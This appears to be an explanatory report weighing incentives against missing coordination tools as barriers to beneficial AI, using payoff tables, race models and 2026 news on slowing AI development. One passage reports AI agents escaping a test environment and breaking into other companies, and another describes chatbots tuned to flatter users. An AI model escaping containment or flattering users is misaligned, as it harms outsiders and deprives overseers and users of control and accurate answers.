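# Whether Incentives or Missing Coordination Tools Most Limit Collectively Beneficial AI

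## What the question asks, and the games behind it

Collectively beneficial AI is AI that people build and use in ways that leave a whole group better off, whether one country or everyone alive. Many who work on AI expect the world to get less of it than it could have, and they give two explanations. One is that the companies, governments and AI programs involved gain by acting against the common good, so someone has to change their incentives. The other is that many of them would accept a better joint outcome but lack the means to find it, agree on it and check that everyone keeps to it.

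The pace of new AI models is a useful example. In this report, a developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models. The heads of two developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say they want to go slower. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in July 2026 that pacing the technology was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman agreed within hours. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and Amodei published a second essay. By then the companies had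 signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. But there were no new laws or real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, and the models kept getting more powerful.

A slower and safer pace would be a collective good, an outcome that benefits a whole group, including members who did not help bring it about. Some people deny this, including David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council. He called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. Suppose, though, that the slower pace is better for everyone and that both companies really prefer it. Why might they still fail to get it?

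Perhaps they face an incentive problem, in which a party does better for itself by acting against the group's interest, even when it knows everything and can talk freely. The company that releases first wins customers and investors whether or not its rival waits. Or perhaps they lack a coordination tool, which is any means by which a group finds, agrees on, checks or enforces a joint action. In that case, each would wait if it could be sure the other would too, but neither can be sure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes both problems. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.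 People disagree about whether the tools would be enough while the pressure remains.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives each diagnosis an exact form. In the tables below, developers A and B each choose once between a careful release and a fast one, without first seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher one means the developer prefers that result after weighing everything, including profit and the risk of disaster.

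| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A does better by being fast in both cases, and so does B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (here, releasing fast) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own, and the only one in this game is for both to be fast.

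Trusting B does not change A's choice. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 3*p* to A on average, and speed is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Speed is ahead by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so A would release fast even if it were certain that B would be careful.

| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

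Here A does best by being careful if B is careful (4 against 3) and fast if B is fast (2 against 0). The game has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast, and both developers prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is also called a trust dilemma or assurance game. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects.

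A's best choice now depends heavily on its beliefs about B. Care is worth 4*p* and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so care is the better choice only when *p* is above 2/3. If A thinks B is equally likely to be careful or fast, it expects 2 from care and 2.5 from speed, so it releases fast even though it would much prefer that both were careful. B is making the same calculation about A, so A also has to guess what B believes about A. It can therefore help for people to say in public what most of them already think. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps to establish common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

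Raising a single payoff can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt table, let *T* stand for the payoff to a developer that releases fast while the other is careful, and keep the other numbers the same. A then does better by being careful when *p* is above 2/(6 − *T*), so as *T* rises, A needs more confidence that B will be careful. The threshold is 2/3 when *T* is 3 and 4/5 when *T* is 3.5. When *T* is 4, A is indifferent even if it is certain that B will be careful. Above 4, A does better by releasing fast whatever it believes about B, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

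Most public statements about the AI race fit either table. Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because all may be safer if they slow together, while any that slows alone risks defeat. That also describes the stag hunt, where the lone careful developer also gets 0. Altman's remark about everyone's interest fits both games too. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what a developer would do if it were sure its rival was waiting. Amodei (2026) touches on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls the commercial race to the bottom very real, but he also reports that when job candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. An advantage in hiring raises the payoff to care, and in the first table any reward over 1 point would make care the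 better choice. Amodei has an obvious stake in the claim and gives no measure of the effect.

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), a primer from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, draws a similar distinction without numerical payoffs. It separates situations in which individual and collective interests diverge, such as the prisoner's dilemma or adversarial AI competition, from those in which they converge, such as settling on common platforms for AI. Collective action is generally easier when interests converge. The stag hunt is a converging case, but a risky one. If two companies fail to agree on a common file format, both suffer, whereas a mismatch in the stag hunt leaves the careful developer with nothing and the fast one with 3.

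### A test for telling the diagnoses apart

A thought experiment separates incentive problems from missing coordination tools. Suppose the parties have full information and can talk freely, but cannot bind one another. If the good outcome would hold under those conditions, they were missing a coordination tool; otherwise, they have an incentive problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mutual promise to be careful would not hold, because A and B would each gain a point by breaking it. In the stag hunt it would hold, because a party that expects the other to be careful loses a point by breaking its promise. Talk alone may still not be enough to get both to be careful in the stag hunt. An A that intends to release fast is better off if B is careful (3 instead of 2), so it has reason to make the same promise as an honest A. The test removes this difficulty by giving B full information. Real developers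 need evidence from verification, in which others check that a party has kept an agreement. Amodei's September essay proposes that evaluators from outside organisations work inside each company with access like an employee's, and he calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable.

Real developers also cannot talk freely. In September 2026 four AI chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action claiming that the developers broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Altman has said that his company need not wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Because developers'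 information and communication are both this restricted, their failure to slow down so far does not by itself show that incentives are to blame.

Enforceable agreements belong in both categories, because they are coordination tools that work by changing payoffs. Suppose that A and B, in the prisoner's dilemma, sign a contract with a fine of 2 for releasing fast. Releasing fast now earns 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while releasing carefully still earns 3 and 0, so care is better in both cases. But the fine has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only one breach in three, the expected fine is 2/3 of a point, which is less than the 1 point gained by releasing fast, so both developers go back to doing that. Inspectors would have to catch more than half of all breaches for the fine to deter them.

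Such a contract is a commitment device, something that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible. A law is another, and in his November essay Amodei asked for one because, he argued, nothing else would ensure that everyone complied. A person who blames incentives will say that the fine made the developers keep their promise. A person who blames missing tools will reply that both developers would gladly have signed if they'd had a contract and an inspector they trusted. The line between incentives and coordination tools is itself disputed.

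Actual proposals tend to mix the two elements. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails pauses certain work, and the others, once notified, pause related work too. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and the precautions meet certain safety thresholds. Nearly all of this is procedure and information, which could be enough in a stag hunt. Yet even the mildest of the four versions, in which pausing is voluntary, relies on public pressure, which makes refusing less attractive to a developer.

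Developers also have to agree on the terms. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into a joint outcome, and a poor one creates an incentive problem of its own. Amodei has suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. If three developers want pauses of 30, 60 and 90 days, and a regulator imposes the average of their stated preferences, honest answers produce a pause of 60 days. But the developer that wants 90 can claim to want 180, which raises the average to 90. If the regulator imposes the middle answer instead, that false claim changes nothing, and no developer can bring the result closer to its own preference by lying. Choosing the middle answer is therefore incentive compatible, which means that each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

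### AI safety as a public good

A release also affects people who have no say in it. If a developer ships a model that criminals can use to break into hospitals, the harm to the hospitals is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Safety also benefits people other than the developer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as one that is available to all and that people can use without leaving less of it for others. A stable climate meets both conditions. Ocean fish stocks fail the second because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest, and satellite networks fail the first because their owners can shut people out.

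Companies pay for safety measures themselves but cannot capture all the benefits, so markets may supply too little safety. Each company is tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer 3 and is worth 2 to each of two developers. If each pays for one measure, both come out 1 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither pays, both get 0. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma.

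Not all public goods have that structure. Suppose the measure in the example works only if both developers adopt it, and is then worth 4 to each. Each developer ends up 1 ahead if both adopt, loses 3 if it adopts alone, and gets 0 if it stays out. Neither can free-ride, and the game is a stag hunt. Or suppose the original measure is worth more than 3 to one large developer even if no one else adopts it. That developer will adopt it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors with the means and motive to supply a public good regardless of what others contribute. They think great powers might supply some AI safety this way, though states that act alone may also feed a race.

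The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods along these lines, and the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied his scheme to advanced AI. Some goods, such as asteroid defence, depend on the single best effort. Others, such as eradicating a disease, depend on the weakest effort, and climate protection depends on the total effort. Common technical standards need only coordination, and Barrett finds that enforcement is not a problem for them if enough countries take part. Mutual restraint, such as not testing nuclear weapons, is hard to enforce. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling very capable AI as single best effort, because one country could have enough reason to solve it for everyone. It classed the problem of stopping governments from seizing the benefits of such AI for themselves as mutual restraint.

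Slower releases also look like a case of mutual restraint, which supports the incentive diagnosis. But they might be possible without an enforcer. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although some had military reasons to. AI Impacts, following Barrett, attributes this to a taboo that rests partly on a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean.

### Four kinds of actor

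The test can have different results for AI agents, developers, states and the public. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Amodei describes them as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents cooperated easily with one another, and the harm fell on outsiders.

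Antitrust law aside, developers ought to find it easy to bargain, because they are few and know each other well. But they also compete for the same customers and investors. States have no world government to enforce a bargain between them, and Amodei says that checking whether authoritarian governments comply is one of the hard parts of his plan.

The public has the opposite problem from the developers. It has many members, and most have too small a stake in any one decision to spend much time on it. High transaction costs, meaning the time, effort and money needed to find partners, bargain, and monitor and enforce a deal, can keep them from acting together even when they all want the same thing. They also can't count on developers to bargain on their behalf. Two companies might agree to wait for better safeguards, or they might agree to skip expensive tests that mainly protect other people.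 They could keep the second agreement without any enforcement, and it could still leave the public worse off.

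## The case that incentives are the main barrier

The people who run the leading AI companies have warned for years that the technology could be disastrous. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Tan 2025, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*), yet all three went on building it. People who blame incentives think the companies know roughly what a better joint outcome would look like but act against it because competition rewards them for doing so.

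Rivalry is only part of the case. A company with no rivals would still leave others to bear some of the harm it causes, and it could still earn more from a product that pleases its users than from one that serves the public. Some people also expect AI to weaken the reasons companies and governments now have to look after people.

### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument about rivalry into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. The model uses these quantities:

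- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

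Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all *n* teams have chosen the same level of safety, *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. A team receives *s* on average if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if it loses, a difference of *se*, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by *d* × *se*/*μ*. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous. That matters only if the team wins, so it lowers the expected payoff by *d*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

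The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *μ* at 1, it looks like this:

| Number of teams | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be. Its gain from cutting corners does not shrink in the same way. Lower enmity makes the race safer because a team loses less when a rival succeeds. If the importance of skill, *μ*, doubles to 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 both choose complete safety, because skimping on safety then gives a smaller advantage.

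The teams would do better if they all chose complete safety. For two teams with *e* and *μ* both at 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 in equilibrium and would be 0.5 under complete safety. But if they agree to complete safety and one secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, that team wins two times in three. Its expected payoff rises to 0.54, while its partner's falls to 0.33. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a team gains by cheating even when it is sure its partner will keep the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly, then cuts them again as the others do the same.

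Extra teams do not always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when many teams compete. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a disaster risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

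In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can choose any level of safety, and the only drawback of safety is a lower chance of winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must each split limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk that it causes doom, the paper's word for an existential catastrophe.

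The economists find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each firm puts a larger part of its share into speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in doom. They also find that a firm can expect to gain by reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Firms in larger markets still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

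Firms may compete for something even if they expect it to be bad for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

For example, suppose the first firm to reach AGI gains 30 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 100 if there is one, including any that dropped out. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is 18% with one developer and rises by two percentage points with each additional firm.

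| Firms racing | Disaster risk | Expected value of reaching AGI first | Each firm's expected payoff if it races | Its expected payoff if it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4.0 | −8.0 | −18 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.4 | −14.2 | −20 |
| 4 | 24% | −1.2 | −18.3 | −22 |
| 5 | 26% | −3.8 | −21.6 | −24 |

The critical size here is between three and four firms. With five firms, even the winner expects to lose 3.8, and every firm would prefer that nobody ever reached AGI, which would leave them all with 0. But no firm can bring that about alone. If it drops out, the other four carry on and it still faces a 24% chance of losing 100. If it stays in, the risk is slightly higher, but it has a one in five chance of winning the prize, which makes racing the better choice.

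Suppose instead that all five agree to stop. A firm that resumed alone would create a risk of only 18%, because it would have no rivals to outpace, and it would expect to gain 6.6. Each firm would therefore have a reason to break the agreement. But if the risk from a lone developer were above about 23%, each firm would stop once it was sure the others had, and the problem would be one of trust.

The theory could also explain why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the AI race. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests need not come from concern for the public, since rules that bind every firm relieve each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could therefore want a law for purely selfish reasons and still refuse to slow down until it passed.

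In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources always bring AGI closer, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed.

### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

Tan argues that a worse possible disaster would not make firms slow down. In the example above, a firm that drops out escapes very little of the risk. If it escaped none, a disaster would harm it equally whether or not it raced, so only the prize would affect its decision. Tan builds a model in which this happens and finds that a larger catastrophe does not deter the players. It widens the range of conditions in which they deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

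The cancellation is exact only if one player's restraint does not affect the risk. In the five-firm example, leaving the race lowers the risk from 26% to 24%, so a large enough disaster changes the decision. If each firm lost 250 in a disaster instead of 100, a firm would expect −60.6 from racing and −60 from dropping out, so it would drop out. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the race is already under way, with rivals speeding up by default. A company that thought its own restraint might slow the others down would have much more to consider.

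Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind the model of critical market size, had earlier reached a different result about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the player with the loosest restrictions determines everyone's risk of catastrophe. The race is most reckless with two competitors and becomes less so as more join, because a small increase in one player's strength is then less likely to decide who wins. In the simplest version, where each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, a player that becomes 1% stronger raises its chance by 0.25 percentage points against one rival, but by 0.16 points against four.

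The two models differ partly because players in the earlier one can tighten or loosen their restrictions without using any resources, whereas firms in the later one divide a fixed pool of resources. Neither model gives much support to a general rule about how many developers are best. But in both, adding a second developer makes the technology more dangerous, and the incentive argument depends on that increase.

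In Polborn's earlier model, the player who most values winning determines how reckless everyone is in equilibrium. A player who took more care than that would lower its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. If a small technological lead is very likely to decide the contest, all the players abandon their restrictions, even when each cares far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning. A company could therefore sincerely dislike the race and still match the least careful company in it.

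People have made such decisions before with very little evidence. Polborn recounts that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the risk so precisely. In an early hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two and a half times as large as the designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of the ingredients.

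These results all follow from assumptions about what the players want, so they show that a destructive race between well-informed competitors is possible, but not that AI companies are in one. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also point out that the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are static, so players can't see a rival slow down and then respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can do this, and a firm keeps going whatever its rival does only while the risk is low relative to the profit from further development.

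### Harm that other people pay for

A company can have bad incentives even without a rival. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 0.5 and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do 100 of damage, so the safeguard prevents 1 of damage on average, and society is 0.5 better off if the developer buys it. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard saves it only 0.1 on average, and the developer is better off without it. The developer would have to bear at least half of the damage for the safeguard to pay for itself.

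A developer might bear so little of the harm because it cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, whatever a court decides. Victims may also be unable to prove whose model hurt them, or may not notice the harm for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes this as a typical market failure and notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

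Even if the developer in the example knew all of these figures and discussed them openly with everyone concerned, the safeguard would still lose it 0.4. More accurate estimates of the damage would only make the developer more certain of that loss.

Developers have too little incentive to be careful even when a disaster would hurt them too. In Tan's model, each of two players counts its own losses from a catastrophe in full but ignores the other's equal losses. Each therefore considers only half the true cost, and both deploy AGI too early. With eight billion people exposed to the same risk, a developer's own losses would be a far smaller part of the total.

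Competition adds to the pressure on governments as well as companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a government may have to choose between advancing AI at home and adopting precautions that slow it down, particularly if it believes other countries are not adopting them.

### What users reward

AI can also benefit society less than it could, even when nothing goes wrong. A developer earns money from the people who choose to use its product, and those people may prefer a product that does little for anyone else.

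A developer could sell either of two versions of a chatbot. One agrees with its users even when they are mistaken, and the other corrects them. People enjoy the agreeable version more, and it earns the developer 10 per user, compared with 8 for the other. The version that corrects people also saves 5 per user for their families, employers and doctors, who would otherwise have to deal with the mistakes. If nothing else differs, the second version is worth 3 more per user to society, but the developer earns 2 more per user by selling the first.

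A company can end up with an agreeable chatbot without deciding to build one. Developers commonly adjust their chatbots towards answers that people rate highly. If people tend to rate pleasant answers higher than accurate ones, these adjustments will make the chatbot more pleasant and less accurate.

Better information would help with part of this. A user who learned that flattery had led her into a bad investment might switch to a more candid chatbot, which would give developers a reason to build one. But information does not help when the user already gets what he wants at someone else's expense. A man who uses a chatbot to write hundreds of fake restaurant reviews already knows what it is doing for him. If one developer's chatbot refuses, he will take his money to another, and the restaurants' customers have no say in that choice.

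The same incentive affects which products get built. An AI tool that helps treat a disease among people who cannot pay for it may do more good than another office assistant, but the office assistant brings in more revenue. Even if a company's managers all agreed that the medical tool would be more valuable, they might be unable to justify it to their investors.

### When people's work loses its value

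Companies and governments invest in people partly because they need them. A firm trains junior employees because it will need experienced ones later. A government pays for schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people do more work and pay more tax. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could remove this reason to invest in people. *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the argument that firms and governments have less to gain from such spending if AI becomes the main source of economic output.

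The name comes from the resource curse, economists' term for how some countries with a lot of oil or minerals end up poorer or worse governed than countries without them. One explanation is that a government with oil money depends less on its people's work, so it has less reason to invest in them.

Suppose a government spends 10 on a child's education and health and later collects 15 in extra tax because she has become a productive worker. Even rulers who care nothing for her will spend the money, because they come out 5 ahead. Now suppose AI can do most of her work more cheaply, and the extra tax falls to 4. The government now loses 6 on the same spending. If it keeps spending, it must have some other reason, such as affection, principle or fear of losing the next election.

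In their introduction to *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine connect this prospect to a trillion-dollar arms race between companies to automate all work, with trillions more to be gained by the winners. Those gains would give companies a reason to build the technology even if they expected it to leave most people with less influence. Workers would also lose strikes as a bargaining tool, because strikes work when an employer needs the strikers, and an employer that could run its business on AI would not need them.

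There are good reasons to doubt that things would go so badly. Elections give people power that does not depend on their productivity, and many governments already pay pensions to millions of citizens who no longer work. Norway invests heavily in its people even though it has a great deal of oil. A defender of the argument could answer that Norway was a stable democracy before it found the oil, and that governments made most of these commitments when they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It is unclear how long the commitments would last without that need.

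The intelligence curse also depends on AI taking over most valuable work. In the same Future of Life Institute podcast, Drago discusses barriers to this, including tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. The curse is still a forecast of how incentives might change, so it cannot explain why AI today benefits people less than it could.

### Why other industries sell safe products

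Airlines and carmakers compete fiercely, yet their products are mostly safe. Amanda Askell discusses why in a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, and in a 2019 paper with Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. She argues that companies in most industries have three standard incentives to make safe products: customers want them, courts can make a company pay for harm, and regulators can forbid dangerous designs. If these incentives are strong enough, companies can compete without neglecting safety. Otherwise, competition can push safety below the level that is best for society.

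Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Suppose a careful version of a product costs $1 more to make and is worth $3 more to a buyer. If buyers can tell the two versions apart, a company can charge $2 more for the careful one, and both sides gain. Otherwise, buyers will not pay extra for either version, and the careful company is left with higher costs. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because the seller knows something the buyer does not. Askell gives it as one reason the usual incentives might be too weak.

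An airline has a much stronger incentive to prevent harm than an AI developer does. When a plane crashes, the public hears about it, investigators can usually find the cause, and many of the victims are the airline's own customers. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, investigators may never learn which model it was, and the hospital may not be one of the developer's customers. Even perfectly informed customers would have little reason to pay more for a model that protects strangers.

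The law could give developers the missing incentive. In the safeguard example, a court that made the developer bear more than half of the damage would give it a reason to buy the safeguard, and a regulator could require the purchase. But courts cannot collect more than a company has, and liability would be of little use after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. As for regulation, the companies' own appeals for a slower pace had produced no new laws when Axios described them.

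The objection still has some force, because developers have stronger incentives to prevent some kinds of harm than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for the most advanced AI, concludes that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. A chatbot that deletes a customer's files is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But the paper argues that companies neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes. Its evidence includes a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are consistent with commercial pressure, but they do not establish how often companies rush tests or whether slower tests would have changed a decision to release.

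Several leading developers have also voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Someone who blames incentives can reply that these may be the measures that cost least or that customers notice. There is little evidence so far about how well the measures work over the long term.

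## The case that coordination tools are what is missing

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 think the world lacks the tools to slow AI down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They see a real risk that once AI research is automated, AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, so the world may need to buy time.

People who share this diagnosis think the AI race is one case of a much wider failure, in which groups pass up agreements that every member would accept. This happens because nobody thinks of the right terms, negotiating would take more effort than the deal is worth, or members can't tell whether the others will keep their word. Overcoming these obstacles is mostly work with information, and AI is reducing the effort such work takes. Building the missing tools may therefore be easier than changing what companies and governments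 want.

### Who signed, and what they doubted

An unofficial copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

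Many people inside the companies want the tools, but it is less clear that the companies would use them. Nearly half of the July signatories worked for Anthropic, and signing did not commit their employers to anything. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

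Some signatories published reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a sudden reaction in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* presents such comments as a sign that the signatories don't really agree.

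Their other worries differ. Dawn Song of Meta warned against arbitrary thresholds that hold back innovation without measuring risk. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules that cover only public models would push the most capable ones into private use, where outsiders could not examine them. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas was wary of regulatory capture and of what governments might do with the technology. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

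The signatories also disagree about what the problem is. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the companies see that the others also want to slow down. That would be true in a stag hunt. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI wrote that she worries about the race unless someone changes the companies' default incentives. Her colleague Alex Zhao thought American companies could probably coordinate fairly easily, and that the contest with China was the larger threat.

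In a letter of 4 September from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington. They thought coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### What two developers would need in order to pause

A request for "technical and governance tools" doesn't specify what the tools should do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), a research agenda for AI that helps people and machines cooperate, usefully divides the work into four capacities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. To see why each matters, suppose two developers, A and B, would each pause for 60 days if the other did too.

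Understanding covers what the world is like, how others behave, what they want and what they believe. A may not know that B would accept a pause. Even if A finds out, B might refuse because it wrongly expects A to cheat, so A also has to understand what B believes about A.

Communication requires common ground as well as a channel. If A takes "pause" to mean no new training and B takes it to mean no new products, each can keep the promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of breaking it. A and B also compete, so each has some reason to mislead the other.

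Commitment makes a promise believable, but its effect depends on whether the promise has conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma table, both developers get 3 if they are careful and 1 if they are fast. If A binds itself to be careful whatever happens, B gets 4 by releasing fast and A gets 0. Suppose instead that each can sign a promise to be careful that is binding only if the other signs too. If B has signed, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, because refusing frees B from its promise and both then release fast. Both developers do best by signing, even though each would gain by cheating if it could.

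Commitment devices are the most ambitious part of the case for coordination tools, because a strong enough one would solve what looks like an incentive problem. Possible devices include reputation, contracts, special hardware and handing the decision to someone else, but they are hard to supply. The survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) reports that prominent researchers consider commitment the greatest obstacle to cooperation between rational AI agents.

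Institutions are the rules and organisations that support the other three capacities. They can be decentralised, as when companies habitually refuse to deal with firms that break their word, or centralised, as with an inspectorate that defines what counts as a pause, hears complaints and issues fines.

### Negotiation through a neutral mediator

In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published sketches of six AI tools that could supply parts of these capacities. It ordered them roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, starting with the easiest:

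- Fast facilitation: an AI system interviews the members of a group separately, maps where they agree, and revises a proposal until they can all live with it.
- Automated negotiation: AI delegates bargain on their users' behalf through a neutral mediator.
- Cheap arbitration: an AI adjudicator settles disputes quickly, so that people can sign deals they would otherwise avoid for fear of legal costs.
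- Background networking: personal assistants look for people whose wants and offers match.
- Structured transparency: an AI system compares what a public body claims with its internal records, without publishing the records.
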